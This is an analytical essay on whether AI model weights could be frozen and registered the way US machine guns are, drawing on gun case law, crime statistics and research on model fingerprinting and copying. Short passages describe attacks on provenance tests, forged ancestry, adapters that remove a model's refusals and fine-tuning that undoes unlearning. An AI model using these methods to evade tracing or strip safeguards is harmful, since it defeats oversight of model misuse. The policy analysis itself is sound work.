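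The court applied the Supreme Court's two-step test from 2022. It first considered whether the words of the Second Amendment cover the conduct, and the judges agreed that they did, because machine guns are arms. The government must then show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Bibas (2026), in *United States v. Berger*, wrote for the court that this tradition lets governments ban weapons "commonly used principally for crime", and that machine guns are not in common use for lawful purposes. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Third Circuit Upholds Federal Machine Gun Ban, Silencer Registration Requirements* (2026) notes that the ruling brought the Third Circuit into line with other appeals courts, which also treat machine guns as "dangerous and unusual" weapons.

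Common use is an awkward test for a weapon whose numbers Congress has frozen. Private owners could not have made machine guns common after 1986, so the ban helps to create the rarity that courts then cite in its favour. Bibas's reasoning is less exposed to this objection because he also considers what people mainly use the weapon for. But the ban affects that too, since it prevents most people from using a machine gun lawfully.

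At least one trial judge has ruled the other way. In August 2024, a federal judge in Kansas dismissed the charges in *United States v. Morgan* against a man accused of possessing a machine gun and a conversion device, finding that the government had not shown a historical tradition supporting the ban. The government appealed to the Tenth Circuit. No federal appeals court seems to have adopted the judge's view since.

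### A near miss in the Fifth Circuit

In a separate challenge, a Texas gun club and three individuals argue that Congress had no power to pass the ban. Congress may regulate commerce between states, but the ban applies to anyone who possesses a new machine gun, even if they made it at home and never took it across a state line. The challengers want to convert their own guns into machine guns within Texas, which they say is not interstate commerce.

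The challengers in *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026) asked all the active judges of the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, to hear the case straight away instead of leaving it to the usual panel of three. The full court can overturn its own precedents, while a panel generally has to follow them. On 4 November, the judges refused by nine votes to eight, so one changed vote would have put the machine gun ban before the full court. Some of the eight may have wanted to hear the case without wanting to strike down the ban.

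Judge Andrew Oldham noted in dissent that the court had recently agreed to reconsider whether the commerce power supports the federal ban on gun possession by felons. That law requires a connection with interstate commerce, which the machine gun ban does not. If the full court narrows Congress's power in the felon case, the gun club's argument will be much stronger. Earlier in 2026 the court also declined to rehear a Second Amendment challenge to the machine gun ban, *United States v. Wilson*. As of December 2026 the ban remains in force, and the gun club can still pursue its appeal before a panel.

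### The tax behind the registry

The registry rests on Congress's power to tax, and a 2025 law put the legal basis for much of it in doubt. From January 2026, Congress cut the NFA's making and transfer taxes to zero for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and some other concealable weapons, but still required owners to register them. Gun-rights groups and businesses sued, arguing that Congress could not use its taxing power to require registration of items it no longer taxed.

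Judge Wesley Hendrix, in Texas, agreed on 5 August 2026. He wrote that the taxing power could not support the Act's rules for the untaxed weapons, because the Act raised no revenue from them, according to Schonfeld's *Federal regulations on firearm silencers, some guns cannot stand, judge rules* (2026). Hendrix gave the government a week to seek a delay. It missed the deadline, and businesses covered by the ruling began selling unregistered silencers for the first time in 92 years, according to Lickenbrock's article for Everytown, *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (2026). Sources quoted in CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) said President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to appeal.

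The judgment protected only the plaintiffs and, in some cases, their members and customers. On 9 October ATF (2026) stopped enforcing registration of the untaxed weapons for everyone, though owners may still register them voluntarily. The Dispute Index's *Was ATF right to stop enforcing registration requirements for silencers* (2026) stresses that this is an enforcement policy, not a repeal, so a later administration could reverse it. But by then the registry might have missed years of new silencers and short-barrelled guns.

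This did not affect machine guns because Congress kept their $200 tax, and ATF states that the NFA's requirements still "apply in full" to them. If Congress cut that tax to zero, Hendrix's reasoning would also threaten the duty to register machine guns. The ban on new ones would survive because it doesn't depend on the tax, but the list that separates lawful machine guns from unlawful ones would start to go out of date.

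Several appeals courts have rejected the 1991 Illinois argument against registering restricted guns, but Hendrix's reasoning could also revive it, because transfers to government bodies and between licensed NFA businesses are exempt from the transfer tax. The government could answer that those businesses pay a yearly tax and that registration helps it enforce the tax on other machine guns. It has also argued that the commerce power would support the NFA without any tax, but Hendrix did not accept that argument.

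## Did the freeze reduce gun crime?

No study seems to have shown that the freeze reduced gun crime. This would be hard to show because people committed so few known crimes with registered machine guns before 1986 that there was little for the freeze to reduce. Most of the machine guns that worry American police today are conversion devices, which come from outside the registry.

### Two killings in Ohio

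Gun owners often repeat that lawfully registered machine guns have been used in only two murders since 1934. The main popular source for the number is GunCite, a website on gun control research, but it says there "appear to have been at least two" such homicides. Gun Trust Lawyer, a legal site, credits GunCite but changes "at least two" to "only" two. Gun forums also copy a version that puts the total at one.

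GunCite took the better-documented case from an FAQ compiled for an internet discussion group. In September 1988 Roger Waller, a police officer in Dayton, Ohio, killed an informant with a MAC-11 submachine gun. He pleaded guilty in 1990 and received 18 years in prison. Even this case may not count as a killing with a legally owned machine gun. According to GunMag Warehouse, a retailer's blog, Waller could get the gun only because he was a police officer, and it is unclear whether he had the federal paperwork for it. The other killing was also in Ohio, in September 1992, and GunCite describes it only as "possibly involving" a legally owned machine gun.

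Another low figure, fewer than ten crimes, comes from an ATF director's testimony to Congress. The criminologist Gary Kleck reported the testimony in a 1997 book, and the website GunCite summarised his account. The summary doesn't give the period the figure covers. Kleck thought the crimes might have been only paperwork violations, such as moving a registered gun to another state without telling ATF.

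Neither figure is a proper count. That would require checking every machine gun that police recover against the registry, and no agency appears to have published such a check. The true number of murders may well be higher than two, but it would have to be enormously higher to matter in national statistics. The United States had more than 10,000 gun murders in 2000, so even ten murders a year with registered machine guns would have been about a tenth of one per cent of the total.

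Taken literally, the list shows no murders in the 52 years before the May 1986 freeze and two, the Ohio killings, in the six years after it. These numbers can't show whether the freeze caused or prevented murders.

### What else kept registered guns out of crime?

Every other control on registered machine guns, including fingerprinting and the $200 tax, was in force before 1986. For decades, buyers also needed a signature from a local police chief or similar official. An owner who used a registered gun in a crime would be using one the government had listed under their name. If these rules had already brought crimes with registered machine guns close to zero, the freeze could not have reduced them much further.

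A robber is unlikely to spend $30,000 on a rifle, and the rifle costs that much because of the freeze. But M16s were still cheap in 1986, and the people who bought them then committed few known crimes. This suggests that vetting and registration explain most of the low crime rate, although people willing to go through that procedure may have been less likely to commit crimes anyway.

Defenders of the freeze can make a better argument from the guns that nobody made. With M16s at 1986 prices, and incomes rising, many more people would probably have bought machine guns over the next forty years. The 3.5 million registered silencers give a rough idea of the possible growth, because until 2026 their buyers faced the same tax and registration but no cut-off date. ATF's *Data & Statistics* puts the number of transferable machine guns at about 234,718 in June 2025. (That is more than the 2016 count,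 but it includes guns that no longer work or have left the country, so the two figures can't settle whether the stock has grown or shrunk.)

A civilian stock of several million machine guns would have meant more thefts and more owners who later became violent, so the freeze plausibly prevented some crimes. The number depends on who the extra buyers would have been, which nobody can observe. If they had behaved like the owners of 1985, the number would be small.

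Too few crimes with registered machine guns are known, about two, to test the freeze's effect by comparing states. With more cases, a researcher could compare states that had already banned civilian machine guns before 1986, where the federal freeze changed little, with states where it stopped a legal trade. If the freeze mattered, crimes with registered guns should have fallen further, or risen less, in the second group.

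Figures from the same years suggest that criminals rarely used machine guns, lawful or illegal, either before or after the freeze. According to GunCite, Kleck found that machine guns were involved in less than 1 per cent of Miami's homicides in 1980, when the city's homicide rate was at its peak. Minneapolis police recovered 2,200 guns between 1987 and 1989, and none was fully automatic. In drug investigations around Detroit in 1991 and 1992, 16 of 2,359 seized guns were machine guns. None of these figures follows one place from before the freeze to after it, so they can't show whether the freeze reduced gun crime.

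### The rise of conversion devices

In November 2026, the sheriff's office in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, announced that detectives had seized nearly 1,000 devices that convert pistols into machine guns, commonly called switches (O'Neal, 2026, *1,000 'Glock switch' machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*).

ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, part of a national study of gun trafficking, gives the number of suspected devices that police recovered in crimes and sent to ATF for tracing. The latest national figure is for 2023.

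| Year | Conversion devices recovered and traced |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | 658 |
| 2020 | 148 |
| 2021 | 1,542 |
| 2022 | 2,924 |
| 2023 | 5,816 |

The 2023 figure is almost nine times that of 2019 and about 39 times that of 2020. ATF attributes the rise to more devices and to police having learned to recognise them. CBS News also reported that ATF gave conversion devices their own category in 2023, whereas earlier records could list a converted gun as a pistol or rifle. Some of the doubling between 2022 and 2023 may therefore be due to relabelling.

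A few large seizures can also distort the series. North Dakota accounts for 980 of the 11,088 devices in the table, almost as many as Texas. Police in North Dakota traced only 17 privately made firearms, a category that includes conversion devices, from 2017 to 2021, so nearly all of the 980 must date from 2022 and 2023. They may come from very few cases. Minnesota's five-year total was 94, less than a tenth of the Hennepin County seizure.

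An older ATF series starts earlier but is inconsistent with this one. It has 814 devices for 2012 to 2016, according to LAist, and 5,454 for 2017 to 2021, according to Everytown. The newer series has only 2,348 for 2019 to 2021. If both series used the same definition, police would have recovered over 3,000 devices in 2017 and 2018 and then far fewer in the next three years. ATF probably counted different things in each series, and it warns that the parameters of its data varied from volume to volume. Both series rise steeply, but combining them would be unreliable.

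Local figures since 2023 are mixed. According to ATF, Chicago police recovered 604 devices in 2024, up from 81 in 2020. Florida had more traced devices than any other state in the five-year series, but its 2024 total was 198, about half the earlier yearly average. ATF cautions that traced guns are not a random sample of the guns criminals use.

Conversion devices are still a small share of what police recover, about 1.1 per cent of the 515,121 crime guns that ATF says police submitted for tracing in 2023. It is also unclear how often people fire guns fitted with them. ATF links privately made firearms as a whole to 1,692 homicide-related offences between 2017 and 2023, but gives no separate figure for conversion devices, and many of the traces follow arrests for possession. Police are finding many more devices, but these figures don't measure how much extra shooting has resulted.

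### Imports and 3D printing

Some devices come from abroad and others from workshops and 3D printers in the United States, but no published figure shows how many come from each source. The closest evidence comes from ATF's trafficking investigations. Agents opened 316 cases involving privately made firearms between 2017 and 2021, closed them by March 2023, and identified the trafficking route in 250. Of those 250 cases, 68 per cent involved trafficking within a single state. Nineteen, or 7.6 per cent, involved supply from abroad, compared with 1.4 per cent of gun trafficking cases of all kinds.

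These are percentages of investigations, most of which were about other homemade guns. One importer might bring in thousands of devices while a home workshop makes ten, so the imported share of devices could be much higher than 7.6 per cent.

CBS News reported that ATF agents in Texas have seen more 3D-printed conversion devices in recent years. In Wisconsin in 2021, investigators searched the home of a convicted felon who was making guns with 3D printers in the basement and trading some for methamphetamine. They found several conversion devices among the guns, and the man later received 46 months in prison. In August 2024, ATF made it easier for police to report printed devices in its tracing system, so better figures may exist in future, but the printed share is unknown for the years in the table.

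### Did the freeze fail, or miss?

The new conversion devices come from a source of supply that the registry doesn't control, so their rise does not mean that the registered civilian stock has leaked. In that narrow sense, the freeze has held. The devices were never registered, and most privately made firearms have no serial number that ATF could trace to a buyer.

Congress did mean to control conversions, which is why the 1986 Act counted single conversion parts as machine guns. As a ban on new machine guns, the law has failed to keep thousands of them out of criminals' hands. Prosecutors can still use it after the fact. When police and ATF agents investigated two men in Ohio who were making and selling guns, prosecutors charged one with violating the 1986 ban, among other offences, and he was sentenced to 71 months.

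The timing counts against the idea that the freeze created the illegal market by pricing ordinary buyers out of the lawful one. The freeze had been in force for three decades before police began to find conversion devices in large numbers, so something else must have changed. Cheap imports and 3D printers are more likely causes. Many of the people caught with the devices would also have had trouble buying a registered machine gun at any price. Of the holders whose age ATF knew, 32 per cent were under 25, including 215 who were 17 or younger. Among traffickers in privately made guns, almost a third of those whose backgrounds agents recorded were convicted felons.

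Reopening the registry would therefore probably do little to reduce demand for switches. Tightening the freeze, for example by stopping owners from selling their registered guns, would do even less, since those guns aren't the source. Officials have instead targeted the pistols and the tools used to make switches. Minnesota is suing Glock, claiming that its handguns are too easy to convert, and in 2024 the Justice Department set up a committee on conversion devices that included the 3D-printing industry. A government considering a freeze on AI weights would likewise need to know how much of the misuse it fears would involve models on its list.

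### The 1994 assault weapons ban

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns with military features, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. The ban lasted ten years. Like the 1986 law, it grandfathered guns and magazines that already existed, but there was no national registry of them, and owners could sell them without ATF approval.

The exempt stock was also far bigger. Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, estimated that Americans owned about 1.5 million assault weapons in 1994, and nearly 25 million guns with large magazines. Between 1995 and 2000, importers lawfully brought in another 4.7 million magazines made abroad before the cut-off date. A magazine stock that large could supply criminals for many years.

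Prices for the banned guns rose by half or more while Congress debated the ban, and manufacturers rushed to produce them. Prices then fell to roughly their old level. Manufacturers could sell legal versions of many of the rifles after removing features such as the bayonet mount, so buyers had little reason to pay extra for an old one. Machine gun collectors had no such substitute, and machine gun prices kept rising.

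In their first evaluation, in 1997, Koper and Jeffrey Roth found that gun murders in 1995 were 6.7 per cent lower than earlier trends would have predicted, but with a single year of data they could not rule out chance. For the second evaluation, in 2004, Koper had police data from several cities. The share of gun crimes involving assault weapons had fallen by 17 to 72 per cent, depending on the city. This is good evidence that a ban on new production can make a type of gun less common in crime even when existing ones remain legal.

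It did not measurably reduce violence. Before the ban, assault weapons were used in about 2 per cent of gun crimes by most estimates, and 8 per cent at most. Criminals could use other guns, and their use of large magazines stayed level or rose in the cities studied, at least through the late 1990s. Koper concluded that none of the decline in gun violence during that decade could clearly be credited to the ban, and that renewing it would probably have only a small effect. He expected any benefit from the magazine limit to come slowly, as the grandfathered stock ran down.

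### The handgun freeze in Washington, D.C.

The District of Columbia's handgun freeze was closer to the 1986 design. From September 1976, residents could keep handguns they had already registered if they re-registered them, but the police registered almost no others. Handguns were common and involved in many deaths, so researchers had enough cases to study.

Colin Loftin and colleagues published the best-known evaluation in 1991. They examined monthly homicides and suicides in the District from 1968 to 1987 and looked for a change when the law took effect. Gun homicides fell abruptly by 3.3 a month, or 25 per cent, and gun suicides by 0.6 a month, or 23 per cent, for a total of about 47 fewer deaths a year. Homicides and suicides by other means did not fall similarly, nor did gun deaths in the nearby suburbs of Maryland and Virginia. The District was losing population in those years, which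 could have reduced gun deaths, but it should have reduced deaths by other means too.

Chester Britt, Gary Kleck and David Bordua challenged the result in 1996. They objected that the suburbs were a poor comparison for a city with far more poverty and murder, and used Baltimore instead. Gun homicides fell there at about the same time, although Baltimore had no such law. When they extended the District's data by two years, to 1989, the apparent effect on homicide disappeared.

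The objection based on a longer study period is the less persuasive one. Murders in Washington soared in the late 1980s with the trade in crack cocaine, and a law can save lives even when a new cause pushes the total up. The comparison with Baltimore is a stronger objection, because if gun homicides fell in both cities and only Washington had frozen its handguns, a common cause could account for much of the drop. This criticism applies mainly to homicide and largely doesn't affect the finding that gun suicides fell, though that fall was 0.6 a month, or about seven deaths a year.

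The freeze also does not easily explain the speed of the fall. Residents kept the handguns they had already registered, so the effect of barring new ones should have grown over years as guns wore out or left the city. Loftin and colleagues instead found a sudden drop. The law also required residents to keep guns at home unloaded and either disassembled or locked, which could have reduced impulsive shootings and suicides at once. If the law did save lives that quickly, the storage rule may have contributed more than the closed registry.

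So researchers have not measured the effect of a freeze apart from the rules around it in any of these cases. The 1994 ban supports the modest claim that an item is used less often in crime after new production ends, but the benefit depends on how much harm the item did before and on what people can use instead. Registered machine guns were already doing very little known harm before the freeze. The freeze may have kept that harm low by preventing a much larger stock, which is a reasonable argument for the policy, but nobody has data that could confirm it.

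## Can model weights be registered as machine guns are?

An agency could keep a list of AI models, but it could not tie an entry to a model as firmly as a serial number ties an entry to a gun. The serial number stays on the receiver whatever else the owner replaces, while a user can change any value in a weights file, including any mark the developer hides there.

### Hashing the file

The simplest substitute for a serial number is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a whole file. SHA-256, a widely used method, gives a 64-character code for a file of any size. If a model had only one weight, stored as the single character 1, its hash would begin 6b86b273. If further training changed the weight to 2, the hash would begin d4735e3a. Changing the last digit of one weight in a model with a trillion weights also produces a completely different code.

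A hash can prove that two files are identical. It can also prove that a model file existed before the cut-off date, if the developer filed the hash with an agency before then, because a good hash function makes it impractical to construct a different file with the same hash. The developer would not have to hand over the weights.

Weights are hard to register by hash because people alter them all the time. Suppose a model has three weights: 0.731, −0.204 and 0.118. Rounding them to save memory gives 0.73, −0.20 and 0.12. Fine-tuning might give 0.733, −0.204 and 0.117, and merging would average them with the weights of another model. Each new file has a hash unrelated to the original's, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before.

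Someone can even change the hash without changing the model's behaviour, by reordering the small calculating units within a layer and moving their connections with them. For a layer with 1,000 units, the number of possible orders has 2,568 digits. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that this reordering needs no retraining.

If police find a machine gun that is not in the federal registry, they have strong evidence of a crime. A missing hash shows only that a model file is not an exact copy of a listed one. The file could be a rounded copy of a lawful model or an entirely new model. A freeze that relied on hashes alone would have to outlaw every altered copy, including a hospital's fine-tuned one. To avoid that, officials would need a way to recognise a listed model after someone has changed it.

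### Traces in the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derived model keeps traces of its parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test that uses these traces to check whether two models are related. Training starts from random numbers, so the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, and the same training could equally well have produced the model with its units shuffled. The test shuffles one model many times, then compares the original and each shuffled version with the other model. If the two models are unrelated, the original is no more likely to match best than any shuffled version, so with 99 shuffles it would match best by luck one time in 100.

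Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5 per cent of the amount used to train Llama 2. Shuffling a model's units after fine-tuning can defeat this version of the test. A second version withstands shuffling because it first pairs up units that behave alike. It identified every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained whole layers from scratch, but unlike the first version, it doesn't give an exact error rate.

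Tang and colleagues recorded how strongly each layer changes a model's internal representation of 200 test prompts, and used that pattern as the model's fingerprint. They compared this method with five earlier ones on models from seven families, using the same similarity threshold for all six.

| What the method compares | Related pairs matched | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
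| Weights, one by one | 91.7% | 0% |
| Combinations of weights that shuffling leaves unchanged | 93.9% | 0% |
| Internal activity (REEF) | 100% | 100% |
| Internal responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| Patterns of attention between words | 100% | 71.4% |
| Changes from layer to layer (the new method) | 100% | 0% |

Using the same threshold for every method probably makes the new method look better by comparison. The attention method, for example, gave related pairs an average similarity of 0.99 and unrelated pairs 0.75, so a stricter threshold might have separated them much better. But a stricter threshold would not fix REEF. Even after Tang and colleagues corrected a bias in its measure, REEF rated one Qwen model as closer to an unrelated model than to its own instruction-tuned version. They suggest this happens because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar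 ways.

The methods that compare weights make few false matches but are less reliable for heavily altered models. One scored versions of Llama 2 at 0.99 after 5 million tokens of further training, 0.46 after 13 billion and 0.02 after 500 billion. The layer-by-layer fingerprint stayed above 0.99 for all of these versions, but fell to about 0.88 for a model that developers had cut from 7 billion weights to 1.3 billion, and to about 0.80 for a merged model.

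The method also withstood an attack on two small models by people who knew how it worked and trained the models to evade it. They evaded it on their own test prompts, but similarity on the owner's secret prompts stayed above the threshold. An agency would therefore have to keep its prompts secret, which could be awkward in a criminal trial because the defence would want to repeat the test.

Fingerprints would need little storage. The fingerprint of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, takes up roughly 0.14 megabytes. But the largest models in the accuracy comparison had only 14 billion weights, so the perfect score may not hold for frontier models.

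### Traces in the answers

An agency investigating a hosted service may only be able to send it prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) used random prompts to test whether one model was derived from another. They checked whether the two models produced the same next token clearly more often than unrelated control models did. Across more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of the true matches. They assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin.

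Other researchers search for more revealing prompts. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts optimised to make a model and its descendants favour particular tokens. In tests on about 700 variants of five base models, the rate of false matches was near zero.

Many models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to get around this by calculating how likely the listed model would have been to write each token of a suspect model's answers. They repeat the calculation with several unrelated models, then use a small neural network to judge which of the models the suspect most resembles. At a setting that wrongly matched 3 per cent of unrelated models, the method identified every variant of Qwen2.5-7B but only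 54 per cent of the variants of Llama 3.1-8B. For the other four source models, it identified between 87 and 93 per cent.

A 3 per cent error rate is too high for screening a large website. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. If an agency compared 200,000 unrelated models with one listed model, it would get about 6,000 false matches. Gun owners can usually resolve a registry error with their own paperwork, but people who download a model have none.

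Similar answers don't always mean that two models share weights, either. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the most likely next tokens of 32 models on 250 prompts, read just before the final layers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.48 between models trained separately on identical data and 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their bases. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the figures were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.33, though each is based on only three pairs. A new model trained on an old model's data could therefore be mistaken for a fine-tuned version of it.

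Wu and colleagues also could not reliably identify the exact parent. They tested five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built on published bases. They ranked the true base first in one case and second in the other four, usually behind a close relative. That helps an investigator draw up a list of possible parents, but a prosecutor would need more evidence if one relative was on the lawful list and another was not.

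### Hidden marks and training records

A developer can also deliberately insert a mark, usually called a watermark, for instance by training a model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a way to generate such marks, which survived rounding and, in most of the models tested, fine-tuning on two other datasets. But as Hu and colleagues note, nobody can add a mark to a model that is already public, so watermarks could not identify the models grandfathered under a freeze.

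*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal patterns behind its refusals, which come from safety training. In tests with 76 derived models, the patterns held up well under rounding, fine-tuning and merging, but they were vulnerable to attempts to break the safety training. People who want to use a model for an attack are likely to try this.

The developer's own records offer firmer evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents exact statistical tests that use the order of a model's training text. Many developers keep that order private, but they could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, and a registry could ask for this at registration. But the tests require either a great deal of text from the suspect model or retraining several models for comparison.

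Tse and colleagues conclude that people can defeat both lineage tests and watermarks "with some effort", though the tools still make anonymous misuse harder. That seems fair, because the high success rates come mostly from models that nobody had disguised, and researchers have tried few of the attacks a determined group could mount.

### Forged ancestry

Most of these tests are meant to catch thieves, who want to hide where a model came from. A freeze that grandfathered published models and their altered copies would also give anyone who trained a new model a reason to pass it off as a descendant of an old one. Researchers have studied this kind of forgery much less, although Tang and colleagues cite work showing that conventional fingerprints are vulnerable to false claims of ownership.

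A developer could also prepare a genuine ancestor for a future model. Zhu and colleagues count two models as related if their training started from the same random weights. A developer could therefore register a file of random weights before the cut-off date, train it into a frontier model years later, and truthfully say that the model descended from registered weights. Gun manufacturers could similarly register bare receivers in May 1986.

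To prevent this, the law would have to limit how much further training a grandfathered model may receive. A lineage test can't enforce such a limit because it would give the same result for a lightly adjusted model as for one like Llemma, whose developers added more than a third as much training as the original model had received.

### What should an entry cover?

Gun law covers both receivers and single conversion parts. Lawmakers would similarly have to choose what unit to register for AI, and each option leaves something out.

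The nearest equivalent to a receiver is the file of base weights produced by the original training. Registering it would cover the most expensive part of the model, which is also the part people build on. But a merged model has several parents, whereas a gun has only one receiver. One Japanese model in Tang and colleagues' tests combines three others. If one parent were grandfathered and another were new, lawmakers would have to decide which one counted. A register of base weights would also miss distilled models, which Zhu and colleagues deliberately treat as independent.

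Users often leave the base weights alone and store their changes in a small add-on file called an adapter. A common technique called LoRA describes the change to a block of weights as the product of two thin strips of numbers. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, the strips might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the block.

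An adapter that removes a model's refusals is much like a conversion device. It is small and cheap, does nothing by itself, and works with any copy of the model it was made for. Lawmakers could treat the adapter itself as a regulated model, but they would need a narrow definition. Gun law covers a single part only if its sole purpose is conversion, whereas an adapter for medical work may weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A user can also permanently merge the adapter into the base weights and delete the adapter file.

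Registering adapters would also miss people who make their own changes. Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge before release. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading versions of these methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Someone could share those ten examples as ordinary text, without sharing any weights.

A registry could cover complete AI systems rather than weights alone. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, argue that policymakers should stop treating AI as a single thing that is either open or closed. They distinguish eight components, including computing power, training data, weights, the operator's standing instructions and the people involved. Registering the whole system would cover the filters and tools that affect how much harm a model can do. But operators constantly change their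 instructions and tools, and it would be unclear whether each change required a new entry. Anyone who downloaded the weights could also run them outside the registered system.

Registering developers would give officials someone to question, inspect and fine, but it would miss everyone who alters a model after its release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models partly deals with this. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model becomes its "provider" once the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That may work for a company, but a person who strips out a model's safeguards and reposts it anonymously is unlikely to register.

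A data centre is the only candidate for registration that is a physical object. It has an address and an owner, and nobody can download a copy of it. Its operator could report which models run there, and inspectors could check the files against a list of hashes. These checks would miss copies on private computers and portable drives, and the operator may not know what customers run on rented machines.

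For closed weights, the best unit to register would probably be each authorised copy. Its entry would give the copy's hash, its host and the data centre that stores it. This would come close to the gun registry, because the developer chooses the hosts and can require them to report any change to the file. If a host rounded the weights to suit its own chips, it could file the new hash. For published weights, an agency could list the model and its hash but could not name the holders.

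### Existing and proposed registries

None of the main AI registries so far seems to record every copy of a model and who holds it. McKernon and colleagues surveyed these registries in September 2024. New York City began with a register of the algorithms its own agencies used, set up under a 2019 mayoral order. It recorded each tool's name, agency, purpose and starting date, and later included details of its training data.

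China announced a national registry in 2021 and expanded it over the next two years. It covers algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion. Providers must file their name, the field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The filing links a service to its provider, much as a company register would. McKernon and colleagues say the registry's main purpose is to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion. As Özcan and colleagues note, China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but they concentrate on matters such as content control and users' rights.

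The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in education or policing, to register basic contact details. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models must notify the European Commission of any that pose systemic risk, and the Commission must publish a list. The Code of Practice adds detail on testing these models, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models against theft. These duties also apply to open-weight models, but developers do not have to record who downloads them.

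The United States came somewhat closer to asking who holds model weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order told developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the model also had potentially dangerous uses, developers had to report who owned its weights and how they protected the weights. These reports would have identified the owner of the original weights, but not everyone with a copy. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

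McKernon and colleagues proposed a fuller registry. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a developer would have to report its legal name and address, the model's size, training data and computing power, its security measures, its test results and whether its weights were open. Companies that used the model would have to check that it was registered. The proposed fields don't include how many copies of the weights exist or who holds them.

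The proposal would also let developers register altered versions of a model as one family. The GPT-3 family had grown from eight models to at least fifty, so a full entry for each would have meant a lot of paperwork. Developers would file a complete new entry only when a version exceeded the family's most capable member by some margin, such as 20 per cent in size, computing power or training data, or after a set number of years.

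That is a sensible way to reduce paperwork, but it could not safely be used in a freeze to separate old models from new ones. If each version became the baseline for the next, four increases of 19 per cent would double a model's size without requiring a new entry.

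## Can a registry stop weights from being copied?

A registry cannot stop people from copying weights that are already public. It could help keep an unpublished model within a short list of approved holders, if every holder keeps the file secure. The gun registry never depended on its holders in this way, because a collector cannot quickly copy a machine gun.

### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link, an ordinary speed in a data centre, carries 10 billion bits a second, so copying the model over it takes 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

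The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 27 July 2026. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) lists the download as 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight. A connection of 10 gigabits a second would carry that in about 21 minutes, and a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 35 hours. The size depends heavily on how precisely each weight is stored. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) estimates that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, would fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight and 1.4 terabytes at half a byte.

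Copying takes no special skill either. The download page for the successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the commands to download and run the model. Unlike gun theft, copying leaves the original in place, so a developer whose weights are stolen still has them and won't notice anything missing.

### Two kinds of stock

The lawful stock of machine guns shrinks by a simple rule. If there are G₀ guns at the cut-off date and a share d of them disappears each year, the number left after t years is:

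G(t) = G₀ × (1 − d)^t

ATF's counts from 2007 and 2016 imply an annual rate of decline, d, of about 0.4 per cent. At that rate, 961 of every 1,000 guns would remain after ten years.

Copies of a model need one more term. Let c be the number of new copies that each existing copy yields in a year:

W(t) = W₀ × (1 + c − d)^t

Weights do not wear out, so losses (d) include only the copies that people delete or lose. The 1986 ban works by keeping additions to the supply (c) at zero for guns. For weights, c depends on how many people want the file and how willing its holders are to share it.

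Suppose one copy leaks, and each holder passes it to one new person every month. After a year there would be 4,096 copies. If the police found and deleted 99 per cent of them, 41 would remain, and sharing at the same pace would restore the full number in under seven months. Destroying 99 per cent of transferable machine guns, by contrast, would reduce their number permanently.

In practice, copying would slow well before everyone had the weights, because few people have any use for a file that large. But the number of copies understates how many people can use the model, since thousands can share one copy on a rented server. An agency that missed one copy could also have missed the source of all the later ones, while missing an unregistered gun would leave only that gun untracked.

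### What a developer gives up on release

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that once someone downloads a model, the developer hosting it loses all its powers over that copy, including the power to limit requests, investigate abuse or update the safeguards. The developer keeps those powers on its own servers, but a customer it bans there can download the weights and keep using the model.

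*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places developers' release options on a scale from internal use to full openness. Developers keep some ability to change the filters or withdraw access at every point short of public download, where they lose it entirely.

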